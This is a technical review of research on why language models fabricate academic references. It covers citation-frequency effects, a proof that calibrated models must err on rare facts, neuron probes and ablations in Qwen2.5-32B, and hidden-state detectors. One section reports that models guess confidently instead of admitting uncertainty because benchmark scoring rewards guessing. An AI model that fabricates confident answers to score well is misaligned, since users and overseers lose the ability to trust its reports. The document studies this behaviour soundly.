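GPT-4.1 chose which papers to name, so the sample leaves out obscure papers it would never suggest. A better way to find a threshold would be to fix a list of papers with different citation counts and ask the model for the details of each. Citation habits also differ between fields, so 90 or 1,248 citations may mean something different in history or medicine than in computer science.

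Results from other models support the broad link between fame and accuracy. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, valid references recurred more consistently than fabricated ones, and the references that recurred most were to famous papers such as U-Net. The fabricated share rose from 27.61% of references dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to enter training text, which would explain the rise. But the models wrote the dates themselves, so the rise may also reflect a tendency to give invented works recent dates.

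The exact figures probably don't carry over to newer models. In a separate experiment, *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) collected 1,000 references from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Between 6% and 12% were to nonexistent works, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. GPT-5.2 got every detail right in 56% of cases without reasoning and 66% with it, compared with 15% for GPT-4.1. Some of the improvement may be because the newer models were asked for famous papers instead of recent ones.

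That experiment also suggests that models can get a field wrong even when they remember the correct details. Niimi asked for journal articles on topics where most important work appears at conferences. With reasoning on, the models presented a conference paper as a journal article in 9% to 10% of references, compared with 3% to 4% with it off. For example, a model moved "Autoformer" from NeurIPS to an IEEE journal and invented an issue and page numbers. The models may have changed details they could recall to satisfy the request.

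The same thing could have happened with GPT-4.1, whose template had a field for a journal. The model cited the paper on retrieval-augmented generation as a journal article, though it appeared at NeurIPS. But it also cited "Switch transformers", a journal article, as a NeurIPS paper, so the template can't explain every wrong venue.

Without access to GPT-4.1's hidden states, we also can't tell whether its errors arise when it retrieves information about a paper or when it later selects from that information.

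### Facts that appear only once

There is also a mathematical argument that models should make errors about rare facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, begin with facts that occur only once in the training text. Suppose the text contains ten statements about what people had for lunch. One statement occurs four times, another three times, and three others once each. The share that occurs once is 3/10, and by a classic statistical result, this estimates the chance that the next statement will be new.

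A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match real frequencies, so it gives about 30% of its probability to unseen statements. Nothing in the training text shows which of these are true, and there are far more possible false lunches than true ones. Nearly all of that 30% therefore goes to falsehoods. In the full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, *n* is the number of training documents:

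error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

With a billion documents, the last term is only about 0.0002. The toy example is far too small for the bound to apply.

The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so a model can't infer them from a pattern, and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the rest. It also assumes that the training documents are true and independent of one another, and that the model writes without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under a weaker version of these assumptions, the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

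*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the errors in some cases but made the model less well calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their argument about facts that occur only once in the training text applies to references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes, so few references occur only once, except very new ones. They suspect instead that models have limited capacity to store so many details. GPT-4.1's errors support this view. It made errors in the reference to a paper with 19,612 citations, which can't have appeared only once in the training text, and seems to have made errors in most references to papers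 above the median of 818 citations. The argument may still apply to details such as the page numbers of an obscure article, especially since developers remove duplicate documents from training text.

### Why models guess instead of declining

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the proof to models that can answer questions with "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. But they stress that errors are inevitable only for calibrated base models. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines would never be wrong, though it would not be calibrated.

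Chat training could teach models to decline when they don't know an answer, but they often guess. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each invented a different title when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Kalai and colleagues blame this guessing on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

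They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline.

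The argument shows what the usual scoring rewards, but the paper includes no experiment that trains models under both scoring systems to measure the effect on fabrication. The biomedical test is consistent with the argument, since few of the models declined often, but Claude Opus 4.8 shows that a model can avoid frequent guessing.

GPT-4.1 had little opportunity to decline to give a reference in Niimi's experiment, because the template allowed blank fields but no explanation. Its error rates might have been lower if it could have replied that it knew of no suitable paper. The printed reference for one nonexistent article, "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", has a title, four authors and a journal but no volume or page numbers, which the model may have left blank because it was uncertain.

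## Which parts of a reference Qwen2.5-32B gets wrong, and which neurons are involved

GPT-4.1 gets some fields of a reference wrong far more often than others, but outsiders can't record its hidden states to find out why. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured how often nine models with public weights got each field wrong, then searched one of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for neurons that cause the errors.

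### Collecting and checking 108,000 references

The nine models have between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each had to write lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, from causal inference to operating systems, in each of eight citation styles, such as APA and IEEE. That makes 50 × 8 × 30 = 12,000 references per model. The models had no search tool and returned every reference as JSON, a structured text format, with fields for title, authors, venue, year and DOI.

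Software then looked up each reference in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. If the reference had a DOI, the software used it to find the record. Otherwise it searched by title and chose among the top ten results by title, first author and year. When the record did not fully support a reference, GPT-5.4-mini searched the web and could override the result. The web search found real papers that OpenAlex lacks, and preprints that later appeared in a journal. Two experts reviewed 200 labels and agreed with 93% of them.

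Starting with the DOI is risky because models often attach a wrong DOI to a real paper. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model supplied DOIs for 12 of 50 publications. All 12 were wrong, and four of them belonged to other works. A DOI that belongs to another work leads the software to the wrong record, so a correct title would count as an error unless the web search corrected the mistake. The wrong DOI might count as correct, since it matches that record.

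### Accuracy by field

The table gives the share of correct fields for six of the models when they listed 15 references.

| Model | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | DOI | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2% | 13.1% | 40.6% | 38.6% | 53.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1% | 7.1% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.4% | 9.1% | 33.8% | 25.9% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
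| Mistral Small 24B | 34.1% | 8.2% | 33.6% | 25.5% | 20.4% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 35.8% | 13.3% | 36.5% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 10.9% | 3.4% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

Authors were the least accurate field for every model and every list length. Chen and colleagues report that venues always came next, followed by titles and years at about the same level, but the smaller DeepSeek model got fewer titles right than venues in lists of 10 and 15.

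Qwen2.5-32B got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, which is odd because it means at least 13% of its references had a "correct" DOI and a wrong title. Chen and colleagues take the high DOI figure as a sign that the model has memorised many exact identifiers. But in an earlier study that Rao and Callison-Burch summarise, models got over 96% of titles right for papers they had not made up, and only 16% to 20% of DOIs. The way DOIs were looked up may have inflated Qwen's figure. DOIs for arXiv preprints consist mostly of a date and a serial number, so almost any plausible number belongs to some preprint. If Qwen often writes DOIs of this kind, many would lead to a real but unrelated record. Anyone with the data could check this guess.

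Larger models do better, as the two Qwen2.5 models show. Topaz and colleagues saw the same in biomedicine, where the smallest model from each developer always named the fewest real papers with a working identifier. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, yet it roughly matches the 14B model, so the parameters it doesn't use for a given token may still help with recall.

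The DeepSeek models in the table are Qwen2.5 models with further training on written reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that this training damages recall, and for the 14B model it clearly did. The evidence from the 32B model is weaker. The DeepSeek version was much less accurate than the ordinary one on DOIs and venues, but in lists of five it was more accurate on authors (19.8% against 16.0%) and years (47.5% against 43.0%).

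The error rate also jumps at the third reference in a list and stays at about that level for later ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that models list the references they remember most reliably first. These may be the most famous papers, which models recall best. Testing whether position itself matters would require asking for the same paper at different places in a list.

This pattern could also explain why longer lists are less accurate on average. If a model got 60% of titles right in the first two positions and 37% after that, it would average 46% for a list of five and 40% for a list of 15. The 60% and 37% are invented to fit Qwen2.5-32B's actual averages of 45.8% and 40.2%. The model's accuracy at any given position could therefore be the same however long the list is.

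Error rates differed by less than four percentage points between any two citation styles, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the models wrote JSON for every style, so they never had to produce an actual APA or IEEE reference. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the order of authors and title affects accuracy, as the one-way nature of recall would predict. If the models followed the template's order, they always wrote the title first and had to recall the authors from it. Ordinary reference lists give little practice in that direction, which may be one reason the models got the author field wrong so often.

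### First authors and full author lists

Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors most easily, which seems to conflict with authors ranking last for Qwen2.5-32B. But Niimi scored first authors and coauthors separately, and coauthors were among the least reliable fields. Chen and colleagues don't state how they scored authors. If they required every name to match, their results for authors would resemble Niimi's for coauthors.

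A model can get most author names right and still get most full author lists wrong. If a paper has six authors and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole list right is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

The biomedical test is the best outside check because its scoring rule is known. Topaz and colleagues accepted an author list only if every name the model gave matched the real list in order, though the list could end early with "et al." Among 7,581 references to real papers with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1%, the year in 95.8% and the author list in 51.7%. In most of the failures, the first author was correct and the coauthors were invented. Scoring only the first author would have brought accuracy for authors much closer to that for journals and years.

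Identifying a paper and recalling its coauthors also seem to be partly separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers with a working identifier about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%. In Qwen2.5-32B's lists of five, 45.8% of references had a correct title and 16.0% had correct authors, so at most 35% of the correctly titled references also had correct authors. That upper limit is within the range of the biomedical results.

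So full-list scoring probably explains most of the disagreement about authors. Chen and colleagues could easily check this, because their software recorded where each author's name begins and ends.

The other fields are harder to reconcile, partly because the three studies count different references.

| | Chen and colleagues | Niimi | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| References counted | All, including nonexistent works | 68 to real papers, each with an error | 7,581 to real papers, with a working identifier |
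| Most reliable fields | Title, year | Title, first author | Journal, year |
| Least reliable fields | Authors | Coauthors, venue, volume, pages | Authors |

Venue accuracy appears nearly perfect in the biomedical test because the test includes only references for which the model also produced a working identifier, and these are presumably papers whose details it reproduces well. For real papers without a working identifier, the journal was right in 67.7% of cases and the year in 65.0%. References to nonexistent works usually have several fields wrong at once, so including them, as Chen and colleagues did, brings the accuracy of those fields closer together.

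Neither of the larger studies supports Niimi's conclusion that models hardly learn publication years, although Chen and colleagues' lookup somewhat favours the year field because it uses the year to choose between records. GPT-4.1's wrong years more likely came from its prompt.

### Reading errors from the hidden states

Chen and colleagues tested whether the hidden states contain signs of an error. They rewrote each of Qwen2.5-32B's references as plain text, with tags around every field, and fed it back into the model. They recorded the hidden state at each token of a field and trained a linear probe to predict whether that field was wrong, using a separate probe for each field at each layer they tested. They kept all references on the same topic together in either the training data or the test data, and each set contained equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

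The author probes had the highest AUC, which fell to 0.892 at layer 8 of 64 and peaked at 0.935 at layer 46. Title probes reached 0.888 at the last layer. DOI probes stayed near 0.878 and venue probes near 0.824. Year probes peaked at 0.830 at layer 2, then declined to 0.790.

Chen and colleagues ask whether the error was settled before the model wrote it, but these scores can't answer that because their probes read the tokens of a finished reference. Suppose a model writes "Kingma and Ba", samples "Deep" by chance and continues with the DeepFM title. When it processes the finished reference, its hidden states at "DeepFM" may well reflect the mismatch with the authors, even if nothing inside the model favoured that title beforehand. To answer the question, a probe would have to read the hidden state just before the first token of the field.

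The order of the tagged text may also partly explain why the author probes did best. The title came first, followed by the authors, venue, year and DOI. Because a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, a mismatch between title and authors can show up in the states at the authors' names but not in those at the title.

The high scores in early layers are a bigger concern. At layer 2, a hidden state contains little beyond the token itself and some of its context, yet the year probe worked best there. It could have learned only that some years are more often wrong than others. In Xu and colleagues' test, references with recent dates were fabricated much more often. An author probe could similarly learn that names from a few famous papers are usually right. Splitting the data by topic only partly prevents this, because "Attention Is All You Need" is a plausible answer for machine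 translation, efficient attention and vision transformers, which are all among the 50 topics.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shows how misleading such cues can be. It compares 22 methods of detecting errors on six collections of answers. Four of the collections put a right and a wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUC of 0.98 without using a model's hidden states. On the other two collections, where models had written their own answers, the same comparison did no better than chance. Probes reached an AUC of about 0.91 on one of those two, but no method clearly beat chance on the other.

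Qwen also wrote its own references, so it wasn't given the answers. But a probe can still learn from the words alone, and Chen and colleagues don't report a control classifier that sees only the text of each field. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the 0.935 for authors comes from anything the model knows. The rise from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46 is better evidence of such knowledge than the peak itself.

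A probe trained on one field was nearly useless on the others. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92 within a field, and between 0.46 and 0.59 across fields. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in different fields separately. This may be right, but probes that had learned surface cues would also fail across fields, because the cues that make a surname suspicious don't help with the digits of a year. A better test for a common error signal would be to train one probe on several fields and try it on a field it had not seen. Probes also transferred noticeably better between fields in Mistral Small 24B, so the separation is weaker there and isn't a general property of language models.

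### Measuring what a neuron contributes

Chen and colleagues then looked for individual neurons linked to errors. The feed-forward part of each layer in Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648 neurons. Each one computes a single number, its activation, and multiplies a fixed vector of weights by it. The sum of the resulting vectors is what the feed-forward part adds to the hidden state. A measure called CETT compares one neuron's contribution with that total:

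CETT = |*a*| × ‖*w*‖ / ‖*y*‖

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, ‖*w*‖ is the length of its weight vector and ‖*y*‖ is the length of the total output. Suppose the total output has length 10. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a weight vector of length 4 adds a vector of length 2, so its CETT is 0.2. A neuron with an activation of −3 and a weight vector of length 0.1 has a CETT of 0.03, although its activation is six times as large in magnitude. The values for a layer needn't add up to 1, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show which tokens a neuron makes more likely.

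CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". *ReLU² Wins* (2024) introduced it to measure how much a layer's output changes when a group of barely active neurons is left out. In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues applied it to single neurons and found that fewer than 0.1% of neurons were enough to predict many wrong answers to factual questions.

Scaling by the layer's output makes neurons easier to compare, but it doesn't seem to improve detection. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on medical questions and found that CETT and plain activations almost always gave AUCs within 0.003 of each other.

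### From 1.8 million neurons to a few dozen

With 64 layers, Qwen2.5-32B has 1,769,472 neurons to choose from. For each reference, Chen and colleagues averaged every neuron's CETT over the tokens of a field. They then trained a classifier to predict errors in that field from these averages, while penalising large weights:

loss = prediction error + α × (0.8 × Σ|*w*| + 0.1 × Σ*w*²)

In this formula, the *w* values are the classifier's weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first part of the penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, the first part tends to keep only one, more or less arbitrarily. The second part counteracts this by favouring weight spread across similar neurons.

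They repeated the procedure on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons selected in at least 13 runs (more than 60%). Finally, they dropped neurons whose activity was associated with correct fields.

| Field | Neurons kept | In layers 0–21 | In layers 22–42 | In layers 43–63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 24.6% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Year | 129 | 16.3% | 37.2% | 46.5% |
| Authors | 78 | 12.8% | 60.3% | 26.9% |
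| Venue | 51 | 49.0% | 19.6% | 31.4% |
| DOI | 30 | 66.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% |

When the team shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the 60% threshold. If each run selects *q* neurons on average, the number expected to pass by chance is at most *q*²/(0.2 × 1,769,472), which is 0.11 when *q* is 200. The selected neurons therefore seem to be related to errors.

But many other neurons could be related to them just as closely. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined 22 neurons that a similar method had selected in Gemma 3 4B. Of these, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they reran the selection on resampled data, the resulting sets overlapped by only 45% to 69% on average. The shared weights and repeated runs that Chen and colleagues used should make their selection more stable, but a neuron that passes every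 run can still be one of hundreds that carry much the same information.

Vankadaru and colleagues compared probes on selected neurons with probes on neurons drawn at random from a single layer. The selected neurons did better mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 there was no difference. The sets for references contain 30 to 224 neurons, so careful selection may make little difference for some of them, although they come from all layers. Chen and colleagues don't test whether their neurons detect errors better than random ones.

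The locations of the neurons are also hard to interpret. Two thirds of the DOI neurons are in the first 22 layers, while the DOI probe worked best at layer 48. This could be because later hidden states retain what earlier layers added. But that doesn't explain why nearly half of the year neurons are in the last third of the model, even though the year probe worked best at layer 2.

### Switching the neurons off

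To test whether the neurons cause errors, Chen and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor β while Qwen2.5-32B wrote new references. A β of 0 switches the neurons off, and a β of 4 makes them four times as active. Because this takes a lot of computation, they used only ten topics, two styles and lists of five references, which gave about 100 references per setting.

The table shows how switching off each field's neurons changed that field's accuracy. The standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance.

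| Field | Unmodified model | Neurons off | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | +6.5 | 5.7 |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | +6.2 | 5.7 |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | −2.0 | 7.1 |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | −6.1 | 6.9 |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | +0.6 | 7.0 |

The standard errors don't come from the paper, but they follow from the accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the number of references *n*:

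standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

For titles, the standard error of the change is √(0.763 × 0.237/100 + 0.828 × 0.172/100) = 0.057, or 5.7 points. A change usually has to be about twice its standard error before we can rule out chance, and all of these changes are well below that. The average change across the five fields is +1.0 points.

The calculation treats all the references as independent, which they are not. The model answered the same prompts in both conditions, so some references probably stayed the same, which would make the comparison more precise. But the 100 references come from only 20 prompts, and a model is likely to name the same papers in both styles, which makes it less precise.

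Accuracy also rose by about six points in cases where it shouldn't have. Making the DOI neurons four times as active raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same level as switching off the author neurons, even though amplifying neurons this way should cause errors. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy by 6.0 points, whereas switching off the year neurons lowered it by 2.0.

Results were most consistent for the author field. Author accuracy was 23.7% with the author neurons off, 24.2% at half strength, 17.5% in the unmodified model, 13.3% at double strength and 8.5% at four times normal strength. The difference between off and four times normal strength is about three standard errors, so the activity of these neurons probably affects how well the model recalls authors. Title accuracy shows no such pattern below normal strength, since its gain shrank to 0.2 points with the title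 neurons at half strength.

Making the neurons four times as active had much larger effects overall. Accuracy on the targeted field fell by 71.6 points for titles, 20.8 for years, 16.5 for DOIs, 9.6 for venues and 9.0 for authors. Chen and colleagues regard this as the clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. However, they never amplified random neurons for comparison, and a large enough change to any neurons can disrupt a model. Amplifying the title neurons also lowered author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like a general loss of recall than a problem specific to titles. The output was still valid JSON in 99% of cases, but the contents of valid JSON can be nonsense.

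### The random control and the p-value

Chen and colleagues also switched off random neurons, in five separate draws. Accuracy fell on every field, by 16.4 points for titles and by 2.2 to 7.7 points for the rest. They take this as a sign that the neurons they had selected are special, because switching those off caused no such drop.

The size of the drop is surprising, because even 224 neurons are only about 0.01% of the total and most neurons contribute little to any one token. About 3% of the outputs in this condition were not valid JSON, but that can explain only a small part of the drop. One of the draws may have included a few neurons that the model needs for everything it writes. If titles had stayed at 76.3% in four draws and fallen to zero in the fifth, the average would have been 61%, close to the reported 59.9%. The paper gives only the average, so we can't check whether this happened.

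The case for the selected neurons rests on comparing them with random ones. Accuracy on the targeted field was on average 8.6 points higher with the selected neurons off than with random neurons off. But 7.6 of those points arise because turning off random neurons lowered accuracy, while turning off the selected neurons raised it only 1.0 point above the unmodified model's.

Chen and colleagues tested the 8.6-point difference with a signed-rank test, which treats the five fields as five observations. They dropped venue because it was a tie. The other four fields all favoured the selected neurons, and they report p = 0.062, just above the usual limit of 0.05. That is the lowest value the test can give with four observations, however large the differences are, because all four would favour the selected neurons by chance with a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. Similarly, the p-value of 0.031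 for amplification is (1/2)⁵, the lowest possible with five fields. The same test gives p = 0.31 for the comparison that matters most to a user, between the model with its selected neurons off and the unmodified model.

The unmodified model got 76.3% of titles right in this experiment, compared with 45.8% in the main one. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the ten topics, since accuracy varies widely between topics. But easier topics should have raised accuracy in every field, and the other four fields hardly changed. For example, accuracy for authors rose from 16.0% to 17.5%, and for DOIs it fell from 54.9% to 54.6%. Perhaps the scoring of titles differed between the two experiments.

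On tasks other than producing references, Cavus and colleagues and Vankadaru and colleagues also found no reliable gain in accuracy from changing neurons that predict errors. A larger experiment could settle whether changing them makes references more accurate. Requesting five references on each of the 50 topics in each of the eight styles would give 2,000 references per setting. If these were independent, the standard error for titles would fall to about 1.3 points, small enough to distinguish a real gain of six points from chance.

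## Detecting fabricated references while the model is writing

The probes that Chen and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-32B, one for each field, were applied to finished references. A warning would be more useful while the model was still writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that scores each token as the model produces it. It looks for fabricated entities, a loose category that covers names, dates, quantities and citations. The team tested it on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

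### Labels from web search

To train the detector, the team needed long answers with every invented detail marked. They started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts, and wrote a set about ten times larger, LongFact++. It has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, 500 questions about US court cases and about 1,000 research questions with a request for references. They told the model in each prompt to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which gives it many chances to invent something.

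Claude 4 Sonnet then copied out the entities in each answer, checked them with web search and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to fit its context as well as exist, so the title *DeepFM* should fail if an answer credits it to Kingma and Ba. The team counted entities with either of the last two labels as invented, so the detector learns to flag real papers that the search can't find as well as papers that don't exist.

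In one check of the labels, a person researched 50 entities independently and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true figure could be from about 71% to 92%. In another check, the team inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (81%) but marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as invented. The detector is scored against the same kind of labels, so even a perfect detector would be marked wrong on some entities.

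### The linear probe and the LoRA probe

The simpler version of the detector is a linear probe on a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The detector converts the probe's score for each token into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity.

An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong, so not every token should need a high score. Training therefore begins by scoring each token separately and gradually shifts to scoring only the highest-scoring token in each entity.

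The second version also trains LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the layers below the probe. These change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, but they also change what the model writes. When the adapters were trained without any constraint in Llama 3.1 8B, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 35.9% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities raised the preference rate to 52.8% and MMLU accuracy to 71.2%, while the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890.

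Since the adapters alter the model, the linear probe is the better guide to what an ordinary model's hidden states contain.

### How well the probes work

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity measures how unlikely the chosen token was, and token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The last column gives the LoRA probe's recall, the share of invented entities it detects, at a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

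| Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | LoRA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| LongFact++ | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 78% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

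The probes clearly outperform the other methods on long answers, including the medical ones, which were not in the training data. Their lead is less secure elsewhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics. The trivia scores also overstate performance, because the team removed the doubtful cases by keeping only questions that a model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

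Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. Most earlier work used short questions, so its probes may do worse on a literature review than their published scores suggest.

These scores cover only the entities that Claude had picked out, so they don't count false alarms in ordinary phrases, which a user would still see. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains one probe to find entity boundaries by predicting whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity, and a second to judge the entity as a whole. Two more probes grade the model's attempts to correct or retract what it wrote. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses a detector that tags each token as the start of an error, the continuation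 of one, or neither.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. They report that the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B on LongFact rose from 0.902 to 0.953. However, recall at a 10% false alarm rate rose by only 1.3 points, from 68.9% to 70.2%. Their table also gives identical figures for AUC and accuracy, which are different quantities. The figures can't both be accuracies, because the precision and recall in the same table would then imply that 18% of the items were invented when one probe was tested and 9% when the other was, on the same data. Their linear probe also scores well above the one Obeso and colleagues trained for the same model (0.838). A more flexible probe may help a little, but these results are not good evidence of a large gain.

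### Reading another model's text

A probe can also check text written by a different model. The text is fed through the probe's own model, and the probe scores that model's hidden states. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five models, AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model's own text. Probes on larger models performed better, though they also had more adapter parameters. Text from larger models was harder to judge, perhaps because it contains correct facts that a smaller model has never learned.

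This helps anyone who uses a closed model, but it complicates the idea that a model registers its own inventions. When Gemma processes an answer by Llama, Gemma's hidden states contain nothing about how Llama produced it. The probe must be using something else, such as whether the details match what Gemma has stored, or whether they are the sort of detail that models tend to invent. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that wrong answers can sometimes be identified from their words alone. A classifier trained only on the text would show how much of the probe's score comes from such cues, but the baselines here do not include one.

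### Citations have no score of their own

Citations are among the detector's stated targets, but the results don't show how well it finds them. About a quarter of the LongFact++ test prompts are research questions that ask for references, and the published AUC combines these with medical, legal and biographical prompts. A breakdown by entity type shows similar scores throughout, but it uses the categories of a standard tagging program, such as person, date and organisation, which don't include references.

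The data includes pieces of references. A random sample of 50 entities contains "Fama, 1970" and the name of a ceramics journal with its volume and pages. But nobody has measured how often the detector flags at least one piece of a fabricated reference, or how often it flags no part of a real one.

Composite references, such as a real title with the wrong authors, are a particular worry. Obeso and colleagues regard errors in how real entities relate to each other as the method's main limitation, because no single entity is invented. Claude sometimes got around this by marking a whole phrase, like a claim that someone joined the National Academy of Sciences in a given year. It could presumably mark a composite reference the same way, but the experiment doesn't test this.

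### What a flag is worth

Suppose, then, that the LoRA probe works as well on whole references as on LongFact entities, with recall *r* of 72% and a false-alarm rate *a* of 10%. How far a user can trust a flag still depends on the share *s* of references that are fabricated:

share of flags that are right = *rs* / (*rs* + *a*(1 − *s*))

If 13% of references are fabricated, this is 0.0936 / (0.0936 + 0.087), or 52%. The table applies the formula to three rates given earlier, using 10,000 references for each.

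| Source of the references | Share fabricated | Fabricated and flagged | Real but flagged | Fabricated and missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, August 2025 | 0.39% | 28 | 996 | 11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, biomedical test | 13.0% | 936 | 870 | 364 | 52% |
| Models first released in 2026, same test | 35.3% | 2,542 | 647 | 988 | 80% |

The detector would be close to useless for published papers, since an editor would have to check 36 flagged references to find one that was fabricated. Its flags are more reliable for raw model output, but it misses so many fabricated references that, in the last row, about one in seven unflagged references would be fabricated.

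A detector that scores each field of a reference separately also has several chances to be wrong. If it scored four fields, each with a 10% false-alarm rate and independent errors, it would flag at least one field in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of correct references. Reducing false alarms for whole references would require a stricter threshold for each field, which would lower recall.

The team also tried letting the detector interrupt the model. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B stopped and declined to answer whenever the detector's score for a token passed 0.5. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers from about 21 to 10. Obeso and colleagues don't consider that good enough for practical use.

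### Checking whether the answers agree

Two other approaches need no access to hidden states. Both assume that a model, asked repeatedly, gives the same answer when it has stored the fact and different answers when it is guessing.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording. In the version tested against the probes, the software cuts the answer off just before an entity and has the model continue ten times. GPT-4.1 then compares the continuations in pairs and groups those that imply each other. If *p* is the share of continuations in each group, then

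semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln(*p*)

Ten continuations with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of 0. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the entropy is 0.80, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. Checking each entity this way requires ten extra generations and 45 pairwise comparisons, while a linear probe requires almost no extra computation.

The method did reasonably well on trivia, where a question has one answer, but its AUC for Llama 3.3 70B was only 0.60 to 0.71 on long answers. One likely reason is that a long answer can often continue correctly in several ways. After "Important papers on this subject include", ten continuations could name ten different real papers. High entropy at that point would be weak evidence about whether the paper the model named exists.

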